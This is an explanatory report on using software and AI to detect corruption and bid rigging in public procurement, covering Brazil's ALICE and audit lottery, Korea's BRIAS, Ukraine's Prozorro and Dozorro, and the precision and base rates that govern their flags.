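# Using AI to monitor state officials and military commanders and hold them to account

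## How officials and commanders are held to account, and what software can add

Accountability means that people who hold public power must answer for how they use it. Ministers answer to parliaments, officers to their commanders and to civilian governments, local governments to auditors, and all of them, at least in theory, to the courts. Software now helps by screening public contracts for signs of fraud, comparing officials' declared wealth with what they own, checking satellite images of weapons sites and sorting footage of possible war crimes. Other uses, such as having AI review secret government decisions, are still proposals.

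*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability. An "actor" has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. Transparency alone is not accountability under this definition either, because a government can publish every contract it signs without any particular body examining them.

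### Why those who delegate see less

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and who knows more about how the work is going. CORE Econ's *Government as economic actor*, a textbook chapter, treats citizens as the principals and the elected leader as their agent. It points out that, unlike an employer or a lender, citizens are many and want different things. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Information passes back up the same chain, and the person reporting at each link has some say over what the next one hears.

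Armed forces are hard to hold to account because they have the weapons and most of the expertise. The political scientist Peter Feaver built a theory of civil-military relations on this point. *Agency Theory*, an essay published by the African conflict-resolution organisation ACCORD, explains it by comparing generals to a car mechanic. The car's owner cannot tell which repairs it needs and must rely on someone who profits from expensive ones. Generals can likewise exaggerate a threat, or the cost of an operation they would rather avoid. Feaver argues that whether they obey depends on whether they expect civilians to detect disobedience and punish it. Unlike standard principal-agent models, his theory does not assume that civilians will punish the disobedience they detect.

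In simplified form, the expected penalty for misconduct is the chance of detection, times the chance of punishment after detection, times the size of the penalty. Software mostly affects the chance of detection. If the chance of punishment is close to zero, for instance because the general is popular or the mayor is the minister's cousin, better detection changes very little.

### Four steps and a road

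Monitoring leads to consequences for an official only if a record exists, a machine flags something in it, a person verifies what was flagged, and someone with authority imposes a sanction. A flag is a mark that a machine puts on a contract, person, image or record for a human to review. It is not a finding of guilt.

Suppose a district official awards a road-resurfacing contract to a friend's firm at twice the going price. The official could keep the job, and the friend the money, for any of four reasons. The file may hold only a lump sum, with no length, thickness or unit prices to compare with other contracts. The file may be complete, but nobody notices it among 40,000 others. A program may flag the contract, but the audit office has only two engineers and neither visits the road. Or an engineer may visit and write a damning report, but it goes to a minister who owes the official a favour.

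*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports a randomised experiment on road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* describes how engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour must have cost, and compared the result with the village's reported spending. When the chance of a government audit rose from 4 to 100 percent, missing expenditure fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percent. Villages that were certain to be audited put more material into their roads, while the prices in their budgets stayed the same. A program that checked only reported prices, without physical measurements of the roads, could therefore have missed the improvement, and presumably much of the theft before it.

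Olken also tested invitations to public meetings where the villagers running the project accounted for the money. More people came, but corruption did not fall on average. One explanation is capture, in which the people a monitoring system is meant to watch, or their allies, control it. Anonymous comment forms had an effect only when schools handed them out, bypassing local officials.

All four steps connected in a case from Jiangshan, a city in eastern China, where 26 firms had bid for a public lighting project. Years later the local anti-corruption authority ran the old tender through its monitoring system, which flagged the winner because its credentials were unremarkable but its marks were well above average. Investigators established that the firm's owner had approached the person in charge of the tender through a local official and had paid 500,000 yuan for the favour, according to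 吕 (2026), in *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on the Phoenix news site, adds that the official was sentenced to two and a half years for bribery in November 2025. China's central anti-corruption body chose to publish this case as a success of technology, so it doesn't show how often such flags uncover wrongdoing.

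Verification is also the step that a government can remove most directly. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* recounts that the second Trump administration, in its first months, fired independent inspectors general, the officials who investigate US federal agencies from within. A program can still produce flags after such firings, but fewer independent people are left to follow them up.

### Who watches whom

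Monitoring runs in four directions, and they differ in which tools are useful and in who can punish.

| Direction | Who watches | Tools that serve it | Where a sanction comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiors over subordinates | Ministries, anti-corruption agencies, commanders | Tender screening; checks on officials' wealth and relatives | The superior, or prosecutors on referral |
| Legislatures and courts over the executive | Committees, audit courts, judges | Models that help choose whom to audit; tools for sorting evidence; proposed AI review of secret decisions | Judges directly; auditors usually through a legislature or minister |
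| The public over the state | Voters, journalists, civic groups | Open contract data; civic screening tools; open-source investigation | Elections; otherwise publicity and pressure |
| States over each other | Treaty partners | Satellites and other remote sensors | No common superior; other states respond as they choose |

An official's superior can act most directly on a warning. In Brazil, an unusual pattern in daily purchasing data triggers an alert that suspends the purchase while officials investigate, according to the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026). But the superior may be involved in the wrongdoing or may prefer not to know about it. The law tries to stop military commanders from using ignorance as an excuse. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they are liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent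 or punish.

Legislatures and courts check the executive from outside its hierarchy, which V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, calls horizontal accountability. Legislators often neglect the routine checks. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) uses the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz's distinction between "police-patrol" oversight, the regular checking of what agencies do, and "fire-alarm" oversight, which responds when somebody complains. Members of the US Congress have tended to prefer fire alarms because patrols take time and win few votes. Software reduces the time patrols take, which is probably the strongest general argument for using it in oversight.

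But it does not make the patrol independent. OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions* (countries' top public auditors) explains that the executive supplies the accounting data auditors start from and later receives their recommendations. This is why OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* includes unrestricted access to information and effective follow-up among its principles of audit independence. These two principles correspond to the first and last of the four steps, and neither is a problem software can solve.

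Citizens can vote a government out, and between elections the press and civic groups can expose misconduct and protest against it. They increasingly expose it through open-source investigation, which draws on publicly available material such as social media posts, satellite images and public records. Ukraine's civic project DOZORRO uses machine learning to score public tenders for likely violations. But Bovens doubts that citizen groups and public panels always provide full accountability, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose a sanction.

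When one state monitors another, no parliament or auditor has authority over both, so the monitored state's consent matters more. Arms-control treaties can rely on cooperative technical means, in which the monitored state helps satellites and other remote sensors observe it, for example by opening a silo hatch at an agreed time.

### What a flag is worth

Judging any detector requires four terms. The base rate is the share of all cases that are of the kind the detector is meant to find. Recall is the share of those cases that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and it directly affects investigators' daily work.

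In a hypothetical country with 100,000 public contracts, 1 percent are corrupt, and a detector flags 80 percent of the corrupt contracts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Corrupt | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 800 divided by 5,750, or about 14 percent. About six out of seven flags point at an honest contract, even though the detector seems accurate. This happens because the base rate of corruption is low. There are 99 honest contracts for every corrupt one, so even a small error rate on the honest ones produces more false flags than true ones. With a base rate of 10 percent, the same detector's precision would be 64 percent. A flag can therefore only be a lead, since anyone who treated all 5,750 as verdicts would punish people over 4,950 honest contracts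 and still miss 200 corrupt ones.

Suppose the country has enough investigators to examine 500 contracts a year, and they always reach the truth. They would find about 5 corrupt contracts by picking at random from all contracts, and about 70 by picking at random from the flagged ones. Another 730 corrupt contracts would be correctly flagged but not examined. If half of the 70 cases end in a penalty, 35 of the 1,000 corrupt deals would be punished. Raising recall to 95 percent would add only about 11 cases a year, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would add more than 50. An office short of staff would therefore benefit more from fewer false alarms and more investigators than from a detector that catches every corrupt contract.

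Real figures are close to the invented ones. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, 2026) describes a system for screening food purchases in Prozorro, Ukraine's public procurement system. The first version flagged 627 of 15,450 items, with a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 0.78, which implies a base rate a little under 2 percent. To be confirmed as an anomaly, an item only had to have a price that an auditor ought to examine. More than half of the confirmed items were data errors, such as the total price of a shipment of frozen fish entered as the price of one kilogram.

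The recall figure is less reliable than it looks, and this is a general problem with detectors. To know what a detector missed, somebody has to check the items it did not flag, which are numerous and mostly dull. In the Ukrainian study, a language model labelled the items and found one case among 247 unflagged ones. One of the researchers, who is not a professional auditor, rechecked 36 of those 247 and would have confirmed six as cases. By that researcher's standard, the detector misses far more than 22 percent of cases.

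Flags can also sway the person checking them. The labelling model confirmed 52 percent of the highest-risk items when it was given the system's decision, and 42 percent in a blind round. The two rounds differed in other ways too, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is a reason to show reviewers the contract before the score.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

Rule-based checks are the oldest kind of software check. A person writes down a condition, and the program marks every record that meets it. Auditors have used computers this way since about the 1960s, according to *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce*, by Willig and Schreyer (2026) of the Swiss Federal Audit Office. Many conditions are based on red-flag indicators, which are measurable features of a tender or contract that are associated with corruption, such as a single bidder. Others are statistical. For example,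 one rule in the Ukrainian system marks any price that lies extremely far outside the middle half of prices for comparable goods. Anyone can see why a rule marked a record, and the rule gives the same result every time. Rules can also be applied to text. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (Muço, 2025) used a dictionary of irregularities that appear in audit reports to build a corruption index for Brazilian towns, and the index explained 71 to 73 percent of the variation in counts made by human readers. However, officials can also read the rules and evade them, for example by arranging for a second bidder.

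A trained classifier works out its own weighting from examples that people have already labelled. The Ukrainian one scores each purchase using 19 measurements, including its distance from the typical price and how far its description departs from those of similar goods. Converting prices per pack into prices per kilogram or litre had already brought the rules to a precision of 0.47 with a recall of 0.95. The classifier raised precision to 0.64 but lowered recall to 0.80, which suits a short-staffed office because a smaller share of the flagged purchases are false alarms. A classifier depends heavily on its labels, however. After a human corrected some of them, this one's lead over the best simple rule was no longer statistically significant. An early version also gave a twelvefold overcharge a lower score than moderate ones, until the researchers constrained the score so that it never fell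 as the price deviation grew. Reliable labels for corruption are scarce, and *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), a study from Ecuador, attributes the slow spread of such methods to this shortage. A classifier whose labels come from past convictions learns to recognise the kinds of corruption that have been caught before.

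Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, take instructions in ordinary language and can read contracts, minutes and emails without a set of labelled cases built for the task. They also have general knowledge that a price rule lacks. The model that labelled the Ukrainian purchases allowed for vanilla sugar costing more than plain sugar, while the human checker took the reference price literally. Language models can also run other tools. Willig and Schreyer sketch an agent that pulls 15,420 accounting entries, passes them through an anomaly detector that leaves 127, ranks those and hands an auditor 23, with a log of each step. These numbers are illustrative, not results. The models' characteristic failure is making things up. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It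 found 50 percent when given one paper at a time and 2.8 percent in large batches, where it also reported absurd errors, such as a "telepathic squirrel", that were in none of the documents. Newer models may well do better, but an auditor who uses one still has to open the file and find the passage. In a 2024 OECD survey of 59 oversight and integrity bodies, about half were exploring generative AI but not yet using it. By autumn 2026 Willig and Schreyer (2026), in *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce*, were telling fellow state auditors that they could no longer treat AI as distant or experimental.

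## Flagging suspicious tenders and bids

Governments usually make large purchases by tender. A public body publishes a notice describing what it wants, firms submit bids, and the body picks a winner on price alone or on price and quality. Cheating takes two main forms. In favouritism, an official steers the contract to a particular firm, for instance by describing a product that only that firm sells. In bid rigging, the firms secretly agree who will win and at what price, which they can do without any official knowing. Bid rigging breaks competition law in every OECD member country, and many of them also treat it as a crime (OECD, 2025). Favouritism mostly leaves traces in the notice and the list of bidders, while bid rigging leaves them in the prices, so detecting them requires different tests.

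### From the notice to the auditor's inbox

Brazil's ALICE screens federal purchases while the tender is still open, so an accurate flag can stop a bad contract from being signed. The Comptroller General's office (CGU), the federal government's internal auditor, built the system because its roughly 1,157 audit staff could not read the 500 or so new tender notices that appeared each day. The paper *ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and two colleagues, all CGU auditors, describes the system's daily routine.

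Each morning the program downloads new public notices from the federal purchasing site, the official gazette and the portals of state-owned companies. The purchasing site had a captcha, a test that keeps robots out. OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice*, an entry in the OECD's collection of public-sector innovations, reports that CGU, itself part of the Brazilian government, first hired people to get past the captcha.

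Raw records then need cleaning. Units can be wrong, as with the Ukrainian frozen fish, and product names can make it hard to match purchases of the same thing, which a program must do before it can compare prices. Ukraine's Prozorro system uses machine learning to predict the right product code from the buyer's description, according to OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*.

ALICE next links each tender to records in 46 government databases, including the tax authority's files and the registers of companies barred from public contracts. It runs 37 automated tests. Some search the documents for wording that restricts competition, others check whether a supplier is eligible, and one compares prices with what the government has paid before.

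The results go out by email to more than 900 users in 312 public bodies. For the most serious alerts, the program also opens a task in CGU's audit system, and an auditor confirms or dismisses the suspicion. A committee of procurement specialists proposes new tests, and the team switches off tests that perform badly. An audit that starts from an alert can take as little as eight days, compared with about 400 for a conventional one. Speed matters because a finding that arrives after the contract is awarded can only help to punish someone or recover money.

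### Red flags and how they add up

Each red-flag indicator has a reason behind it. A deadline of a few days favours a firm that knew about the tender beforehand. A specification that copies one manufacturer's exact dimensions excludes other manufacturers' products. A single bid may mean that rivals stayed away because they expected the result. Generous contract changes after the award let a winner bid low and recover the money later. Redflags.eu, which the Hungarian group K-Monitor and Transparency International Hungary launched in 2015, checks Hungarian tenders from the EU's database against 40 such indicators. Transparency International Ukraine's *Analytics for procurement* describes the site's additional "pink flags", which mark purchases made or won by organisations already in K-Monitor's database of corruption cases.

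All of these have innocent explanations too. The OECD notes that they can reflect the structure of a market or the limited capacity of purchasing staff. For example, a remote district may have only one firm with an asphalt plant.

Any one flag is weak, so most systems combine several into a score, usually a weighted sum. The best-documented example is South Korea's Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS), which the country's competition authority, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), has run since 2006. The KFTC explained the scoring in its contribution to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022). A bid for ordinary goods and services can score up to 100 points. Up to 40 of these depend on the win rate, which is the winning price divided by the price the government expected to pay. A win rate of 99 percent or more scores all 40, and one between 98 and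 99 percent scores 35.

The win rate is weighted so heavily because a firm that knows it will win has no reason to bid low. In a cartel of ready-mix concrete suppliers, winning bids averaged 99.91 percent of the set price over four years, according to Asia Business Daily's *17 Companies and Associations Fined 19.8 Billion KRW for Collusion*.

A bid with more than 85 points goes on to a second stage. BRIAS groups it with other bids for the same product, looks at how often that group has scored above 85 in the past three years, and calculates

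final score = 0.7 × bid score + 0.3 × group score.

So a bid with 88 points would get a final score of 73.6 if its product group scores 40, and 90.1 if the group scores 95. The final score determines which of three levels of monitoring the bid gets. An officer then adds information that the score doesn't include, such as how the bidders know each other, and decides which cases to investigate.

Weights that suit one kind of purchase can mislead on another. Until 2018, BRIAS applied the same four measures to every tender. When firms compete on design as well as price, they spend heavily on plans and charge more to cover the cost, so honest tenders could look rigged. The KFTC reviewed five years of its own decisions and built separate measures for each type of tender. For design tenders, it now also compares the bidders' design scores and the sizes of their consortia.

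The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) describes BRIAS, its system for detecting bid rigging, as a points table, but *AI in public procurement*, a survey by the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes open contract data, credits it with "sophisticated AI models".

### Spread and spacing of bids

Honest bidders have different costs and make different guesses, so their bids spread out. Conspirators who have agreed on a winner only need the others to bid higher, and they often place those losing bids close together just above the winning one. A common screen for this is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean:

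CV = s / m, where s = √[Σ(bᵢ − m)² / (n − 1)]

Here bᵢ is each bid, n is the number of bids and m is the mean bid. A second screen divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids. The table shows both screens applied to invented bids for the same job, in thousands of euros.

| Tender | Bids | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Gap screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
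| Competitive | 80, 88, 95, 103, 114 | 96 | 13.2 | 13.7% | 0.7 |
| Rigged | 110, 117, 118, 119, 121 | 117 | 4.2 | 3.6% | 4.1 |
| Rigged with the screens in mind | 110, 119, 128, 137, 150 | 128.8 | 15.5 | 12.1% | 0.7 |

The ordinary rigged tender stands out on both measures, but the last row shows how easily a cartel can evade both measures. Its losing bids are fictitious, so it can spread them out without losing any money, and the buyer still pays 110 instead of 80.

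The win rate is harder to manipulate. If the buyer expected to pay 111, both rigged tenders have a win rate of 99 percent and the competitive one has 72 percent. The cartel can lower its win rate only by charging less, which is what the authority wants. In general, an indicator that costs money to evade should get more weight than one that bidders can evade for free.

A low coefficient of variation among bids does not prove collusion. Diesel bids, for example, bunch together because every supplier pays roughly the same wholesale price, so an investigator has to compare a tender with others in the same market.

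Researchers have also trained algorithms on auctions with known cartels, and the OECD reports that these algorithms detected collusion with 81 to 95 percent accuracy. Those figures are a poor guide to how well the algorithms would do on a whole country's tenders, because if one tender in 100 is rigged, a program that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate.

Some schemes only show up over several years. Son (2025), in *Recent Competition Policies and Cases on Bid Rigging in Korea*, describes two suppliers of a water-treatment chemical that divided up contracts between 2019 and 2023. One won 14 and the other 17, typically at over 95 percent of the expected price. The KFTC fined them 391 million won (about 273,000 US dollars). Son, an official in the KFTC's bid-rigging division, compares BRIAS to a surveillance camera and says it cannot prove an agreement, so investigators still need messages,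 documents or a confession.

### Shared owners, accountants and addresses

Bidders may also be competitors in name only. A program can look for this by mapping the connections between firms, people, addresses and phone numbers as a network. Menezes (2022), in a master's dissertation on ALICE, reproduces a list of suspicious ties from Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU. It includes bidders whose partners are relatives, bidders that share a former partner, an accountant, an address or an email account, and a head office bidding against its own branch. The list singles out tenders with only two participants, where such a tie would mean there was no competition. Another test looks for banned businesspeople who return through a relative's firm.

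Asia Business Daily's *'Competitors in Name Only' Sweep Bids for Six Years* reports that two Korean firms that inspected bridges and dams underwater had won 16 tenders in a row, and that one chief executive effectively controlled both. The firms assigned staff to each other to do better in the evaluations. Ties like a shared accountant are much weaker evidence of collusion, particularly in a small town with only one accountant.

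The UK Public Sector Fraud Authority's Single Network Analytics Platform (SNAP) applies network analysis to contracts, grants and loans. It first works out which records in different databases refer to the same person or company (entity resolution), then maps the connections between them and scores the riskiest actors. The 2024 version checks names against 18,000 entities under UK or US sanctions, 1,000 that the World Bank has barred and 647,000 dormant British companies. The Open Contracting Partnership's entry on SNAP gives no figures for frauds stopped, money recovered or people sanctioned, so it does not establish whether the platform works.

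### Anomalies and tender documents

Anomaly detection does not need labelled cases. The program learns what tenders normally look like and flags those that differ, for example in their combination of price, timing and number of bidders. Paraguay's procurement agency has such a model and relates the patterns it finds to tenders in which a complaint succeeded. The lighting contract in Jiangshan, China, was flagged on a similar basis, because the winner's scores were unusually high for its credentials.

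A model that flags unusual tenders will often flag honest ones, such as an emergency purchase of ventilators. Where corruption is routine, it will also miss corrupt tenders because they look normal.

The text of tender documents contains clues that prices and dates don't. In Hungary, researchers trained a classifier on 119,000 government tenders from 2011 to 2020, and adding the text of the documents raised its accuracy from 77 to 82 percent, according to the OECD. The gain is modest, but it suggests that officials who favour a firm leave some of the evidence in their wording.

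Unlike ALICE's fixed text patterns, language models can recognise that two differently worded items are the same product. The TCU, which received a copy of ALICE from CGU in 2016 and developed its own version, is testing this in a system called Alice 360. As Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues describe in *Alice360*, a language model extracts item descriptions from the tender PDFs. The software then searches past purchases for similar descriptions, a language model checks that the matches are comparable, and a statistical routine calculates a normal price range. Each alert lists the method, the price limits and the comparison purchases so that an auditor can check them. If the system finds fewer than three comparable items, it returns "inconclusive".

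In a small pilot sample of medicines, fuel and information technology, Alice 360 had a precision of 94.1 percent. Reviewers checked only whether the system had found similar items, so this figure does not show how often a flagged price was really too high, let alone how often anyone was corrupt. Mendonça and colleagues also estimate that the system would prioritise about R$133 billion of purchases out of R$591 billion, which is more than a fifth of the total and a large share for a shortlist. They also mention savings, but these are expectations.

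### What ALICE's numbers measure

CGU has published more figures than most operators of such systems. The figures below come from OECD OPSI for 2019 to 2023, the regional newspaper Jornal Panorama Minas for 2024, and CGU's annual management report, *Relatório de Gestão* (2026), for 2025.

| Period | Purchases analysed | Audits started | Value of purchases under audit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
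| 2019–2022 | not given | not given | not given | R$9.7 billion in tenders suspended or cancelled; R$1.3 billion in benefits |
| 2023 | 190,923 | 203 | R$27 billion | not given |
| 2024 | 118,069 | 206 | R$25.6 billion | R$257 million saved in completed audits |
| 2025 | 193,435 or 284,279 | 317 | over R$35 billion | R$2.98 billion or R$2.98 million in benefits |

The middle three columns measure activity. In 2023, auditors looked at contracts worth R$27 billion (over 4.5 billion US dollars), and most of that money may have been well spent. Savings in 2024 came to about 1 percent of the value under audit, although some audits were still running.

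The 2025 entries include alternative figures because the CGU report is inconsistent. It gives a total of 193,435 purchases, but its breakdown by type of agency adds up to 284,279. The benefits are in billions in the foreword but in millions in the results chapter. Apparently nobody noticed this thousandfold error before publication, so CGU probably makes little use of the benefits figure in running the system.

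The same report shows that few flags lead to an audit. In 2025, 10 percent of purchases by agencies that CGU audits directly, or 8,790 purchases, had important alerts. Even if all 317 audits began with one of these purchases, auditors examined only about one in 28 of them. Borges and colleagues say that fewer false alarms raised users' trust, but they do not report what share of alerts auditors confirm, so outsiders cannot calculate ALICE's precision.

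Menezes reviewed purchases that the audit court had challenged after ALICE alerts between 2017 and 2020, and the cases show what gets counted as a "saving". An army school for sergeants had planned to spend R$473,760 on catering for 14 events, with prawns, cheese boards and a Japanese food station. The school had already approved the tender result when the court contacted it, but cancelled the purchase two days later. An air force unit withdrew a tender for tents, stages and portable toilets, then published it again with an estimate of R$1.02 million instead of R$4.65 million. The estimate for renting a toilet fell from R$1,447 to R$300. The difference between the two total estimates does not measure the money saved, because quantities also changed and competition might have lowered the original prices anyway. A proper estimate of savings would require comparing tenders that ALICE screened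 with similar ones that it did not, and nobody seems to have done this.

Nearly half of the purchases on Menezes's list came from military units, so the system does reach the armed forces. Menezes searched the court's website for the officials who had signed the papers and found no penalties in the catering and tent-hire cases, or in two tenders by the national education research institute. Menezes also wanted to interview the court's staff, but after six months the court had not authorised it. An inflated estimate can be carelessness, and correcting it early is useful. But ALICE mostly improves purchases before they happen, and the people responsible for them rarely seem to have been held to account.

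### Fines in Korea

BRIAS has a clearer record on sanctions, although it uncovered only three cases between 2006 and September 2015. Results improved after the 2018 upgrade. From 2018 to 2021 the KFTC opened 26 investigations based on BRIAS, fined firms in nine of them a total of 13.4 billion won (roughly 10 million US dollars) and closed four with warnings. It did not report the outcome of the other 13.

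The record since then is less clear. In its contribution to OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), the KFTC counts 10 bid-rigging cases from BRIAS over the past eight years. If it counted the same way both times, nearly all of the successes came before 2022. But it may have counted differently, because Son presents the water-treatment case as a BRIAS success, and the contracts in that case ran until 2023. Meanwhile, the number of tenders BRIAS analyses each year rose from 25,520 in 2018 to 40,170 in 2023.

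The Open Contracting Partnership reports that fines came to nearly 40 times BRIAS's maintenance costs over seven years. This is the best outcome figure for any of the systems here, but maintenance presumably leaves out the salaries of the investigators who turned scores into cases. The ratio also counts all the fines as results of BRIAS, although the KFTC might have caught some of the cartels without it. The KFTC itself says that insiders who confess in return for leniency often provide the decisive trigger in bid-rigging cases. The fines also don't show whether public bodies paid less afterwards, which nobody appears to have measured.

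Whether BRIAS deters collusion is just as uncertain. The KFTC mentions the system in press releases so that companies know it is watching. Yet one of the best-known cartels it has caught, a group of five manhole-cover makers that it fined 2.1 billion won, had colluded for ten years, according to Asia Business Daily's *10-Year Manhole Cover Collusion... Heavy Fines Imposed on 5 Companies*, even though BRIAS was running throughout.

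The people who pay these fines are also company owners. Prosecutors or the buying agency would deal with an official who helped a cartel, and BRIAS has no measure aimed at officials.

### Citizens as reviewers in Ukraine

In Ukraine, anyone can review tenders, because Prozorro has published data on all public procurement since 2016. More than 30,000 people a year use its analysis tools, which covered transactions worth 21 billion euros in 2023. The OECD also cites savings of 250 million euros since 2021, but it attributes them to policy changes on correcting tenders, so they do not measure the effect of flagging individual tenders.

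Since November 2017, Dozorro, the citizen monitor that Transparency International Ukraine runs on top of Prozorro, has processed about 41,000 risky tenders, sent about 37,000 appeals to buyers and regulators, and "fixed" more than 5,800 tenders worth over 273 million US dollars. That is about one risky tender in seven, a respectable rate for a group with no power to order anything. However, the 273 million dollars is the value of the tenders rather than money saved, and Transparency International Ukraine does not define "fixed". It also doesn't say how many officials faced a penalty, or how many of the 41,000 tenders came from software and how many from volunteers reading notices.

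### Scarce cases, patchy data and stalled pilots

BRIAS yields little more than one sanctioned case a year, so the KFTC has few confirmed cases to improve it with. When the KFTC described the system in 2022, its measures still reflected decisions made before 2018. One officer, who also had other investigations to run, was responsible for updating the measures and choosing cases. The officer had no set criteria for choosing them, and the KFTC conceded that this could lead to bias or mistakes.

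Missing data leaves whole markets unmonitored. In 2015 BRIAS collected data on purchases of goods and services only above 500 million won, which covered 4 percent of the contracts on Korea's main procurement platform. It also left out a fast-growing online catalogue scheme, where the KFTC considered the risk of collusion high. It did not cover companies owned by local governments until the legislature changed the law in December 2023. The Hungarian indicators rely almost entirely on the EU's tender database because Hungary has no open company register, which makes it hard to check who owns the bidders.

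Many projects never get past a trial. The Open Contracting Partnership blames legal and institutional limits, weak data and uncertainty about how to use the tools in decisions. Even ALICE stopped for a time in 2016 because of technical and organisational problems, and its builders credit its revival to support from senior management. That support is easy to lose, because the managers who fund such a system also run agencies it can embarrass.

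Bidders and officials can also adapt, but the evidence for this is thin. The KFTC says that collusion will become more secretive and that its indicators need regular updating, but it doesn't describe any cartel that changed its behaviour to avoid detection. It reports that the number of bids scoring 85 or more fell from 1,227 in 2017 to 297 in 2021. The KFTC credits better measures, which is plausible, but the number would also have fallen if cartels had learned to keep their scores below 85.

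Letting officials see the warnings and publishing tender data could both make it easier for wrongdoers to adapt to monitoring. In 2025 CGU connected ALICE to the federal purchasing site so that officials can check their tender documents before publishing them. This helps honest officials fix mistakes, but it could also help dishonest ones reword a tailored specification until the warnings stop. Dozorro's volunteers depend on published tender data, but the OECD warns that full disclosure can help bidders collude, especially in markets with few suppliers, because cartel members can use the published bids to check that nobody has broken their agreement.

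## Choosing which governments to audit, and what audits achieve

Tender screening covers only public money spent through tenders, and it cannot show whether a clinic that a town paid for exists, so auditors have to go and check. No national audit office can visit every town every year, so each has to choose which to visit. Brazil chose towns by lottery for over a decade, and the most detailed study of whether a model could choose better used the results of those audits.

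### Brazil's audit lottery

In April 2003 the Brazilian government began using the national lottery's machinery to pick municipalities at random for audit. CGU, the federal auditor that later built ALICE, held about four draws a year and picked 50 to 60 municipalities each time, excluding cities of more than 500,000 people. Muço counts 2,194 inspections between 2003 and 2011, in a country of 5,570 municipalities.

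A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent a couple of weeks in each town. They checked a random selection of the federal transfers the town had received over the previous three or four years, put their allegations to the mayor, and published a report, often with photographs.

The government chose a lottery because it was fair, but the lottery also gave researchers a rare unbiased sample. Towns drawn by lot resemble the towns left out, so the share of audited towns with corruption is a good estimate for the rest. Most data on corruption describe the people who got caught. The Colombian models in *Predicting politicians misconduct*, for example, were trained on the Inspector General's disciplinary prosecutions of mayors. If such an office pursues opposition mayors more eagerly, or catches careless thieves more often than careful ones, a model trained on its cases will reproduce the pattern.

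The lottery removes bias from the choice of towns but not from the auditors' work, so researchers overstate slightly when they call the results ground truth. If a mayor steals but leaves perfect receipts, auditors may record the town as honest.

The base rate also depends on the definition of corruption. In one widely used coding of the audit reports, which covers the 1,481 municipalities in the first 29 draws, 42 percent of towns had "narrow" corruption at their first audit, meaning serious irregularities such as fraud, favouritism, illegal procurement and inflated invoices. Under a broader definition that includes possible mismanagement, the share was 76 percent. Both figures are far above the 1 percent of contracts that were corrupt in the earlier invented example, so it is much easier for a model to flag corrupt towns than corrupt contracts.

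### Predicting corruption from a budget

In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (2025), Ash, Galletta and Giommoni trained a classifier to predict narrow corruption from 797 items in municipal budgets between 2001 and 2012, including spending on agriculture, property tax receipts, cash balances and civil servants' travel allowances.

Their method, gradient-boosted trees, builds on the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether transport spending exceeds a certain amount, that ends in a prediction. A single tree makes many mistakes, so gradient boosting adds more trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. The final score is the sum of many small corrections. The model averaged 64 trees with about 12,200 branching points.

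The researchers split the budgets of audited towns into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The model was right 72 percent of the time. Always answering "not corrupt" would have been right 58 percent of the time, and a standard logistic regression did slightly worse than that.

Ash and colleagues also report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.77 in their working paper. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen corrupt town a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. According to the appendix to the published article, the model flagged 1,248 of the 2,241 yearly budgets from corrupt administrations and wrongly flagged 486 of the 3,058 others. So 72 percent of the budgets it flagged came from corrupt administrations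 (its precision), and it caught 56 percent of all the budgets from corrupt administrations (its recall).

These figures probably overstate the model's performance. Each label applies to a mayor's whole term, so a town's 2005 budget could be in the training data while its 2006 budget, with the same label, was in the test data. A flexible model can then score well by recognising the town. When Ash and colleagues put all of a town's budgets in either the training data or the test data, accuracy fell to 62.5 percent and the AUC to 0.63. This stricter test is closer to what an audit office needs, because most towns on its list have never been audited.

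An auditor would also struggle to explain to a mayor why the model ranked a town where it did. Only 55 of the 454 budget items it used always moved the score in the same direction. More spending on agriculture, for example, could raise the predicted risk in one town and lower it in another. The items that most influenced its predictions tended to appear more often in the auditors' reports, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

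### What targeting would gain

The researchers then simulated CGU using the model in place of the lottery. CGU audited about 203 municipalities a year, so in the simulation it audits the 203 with the highest predicted risk. The table uses the shares in the December 2021 working paper by Ash and colleagues, and its middle column multiplies them by 203.

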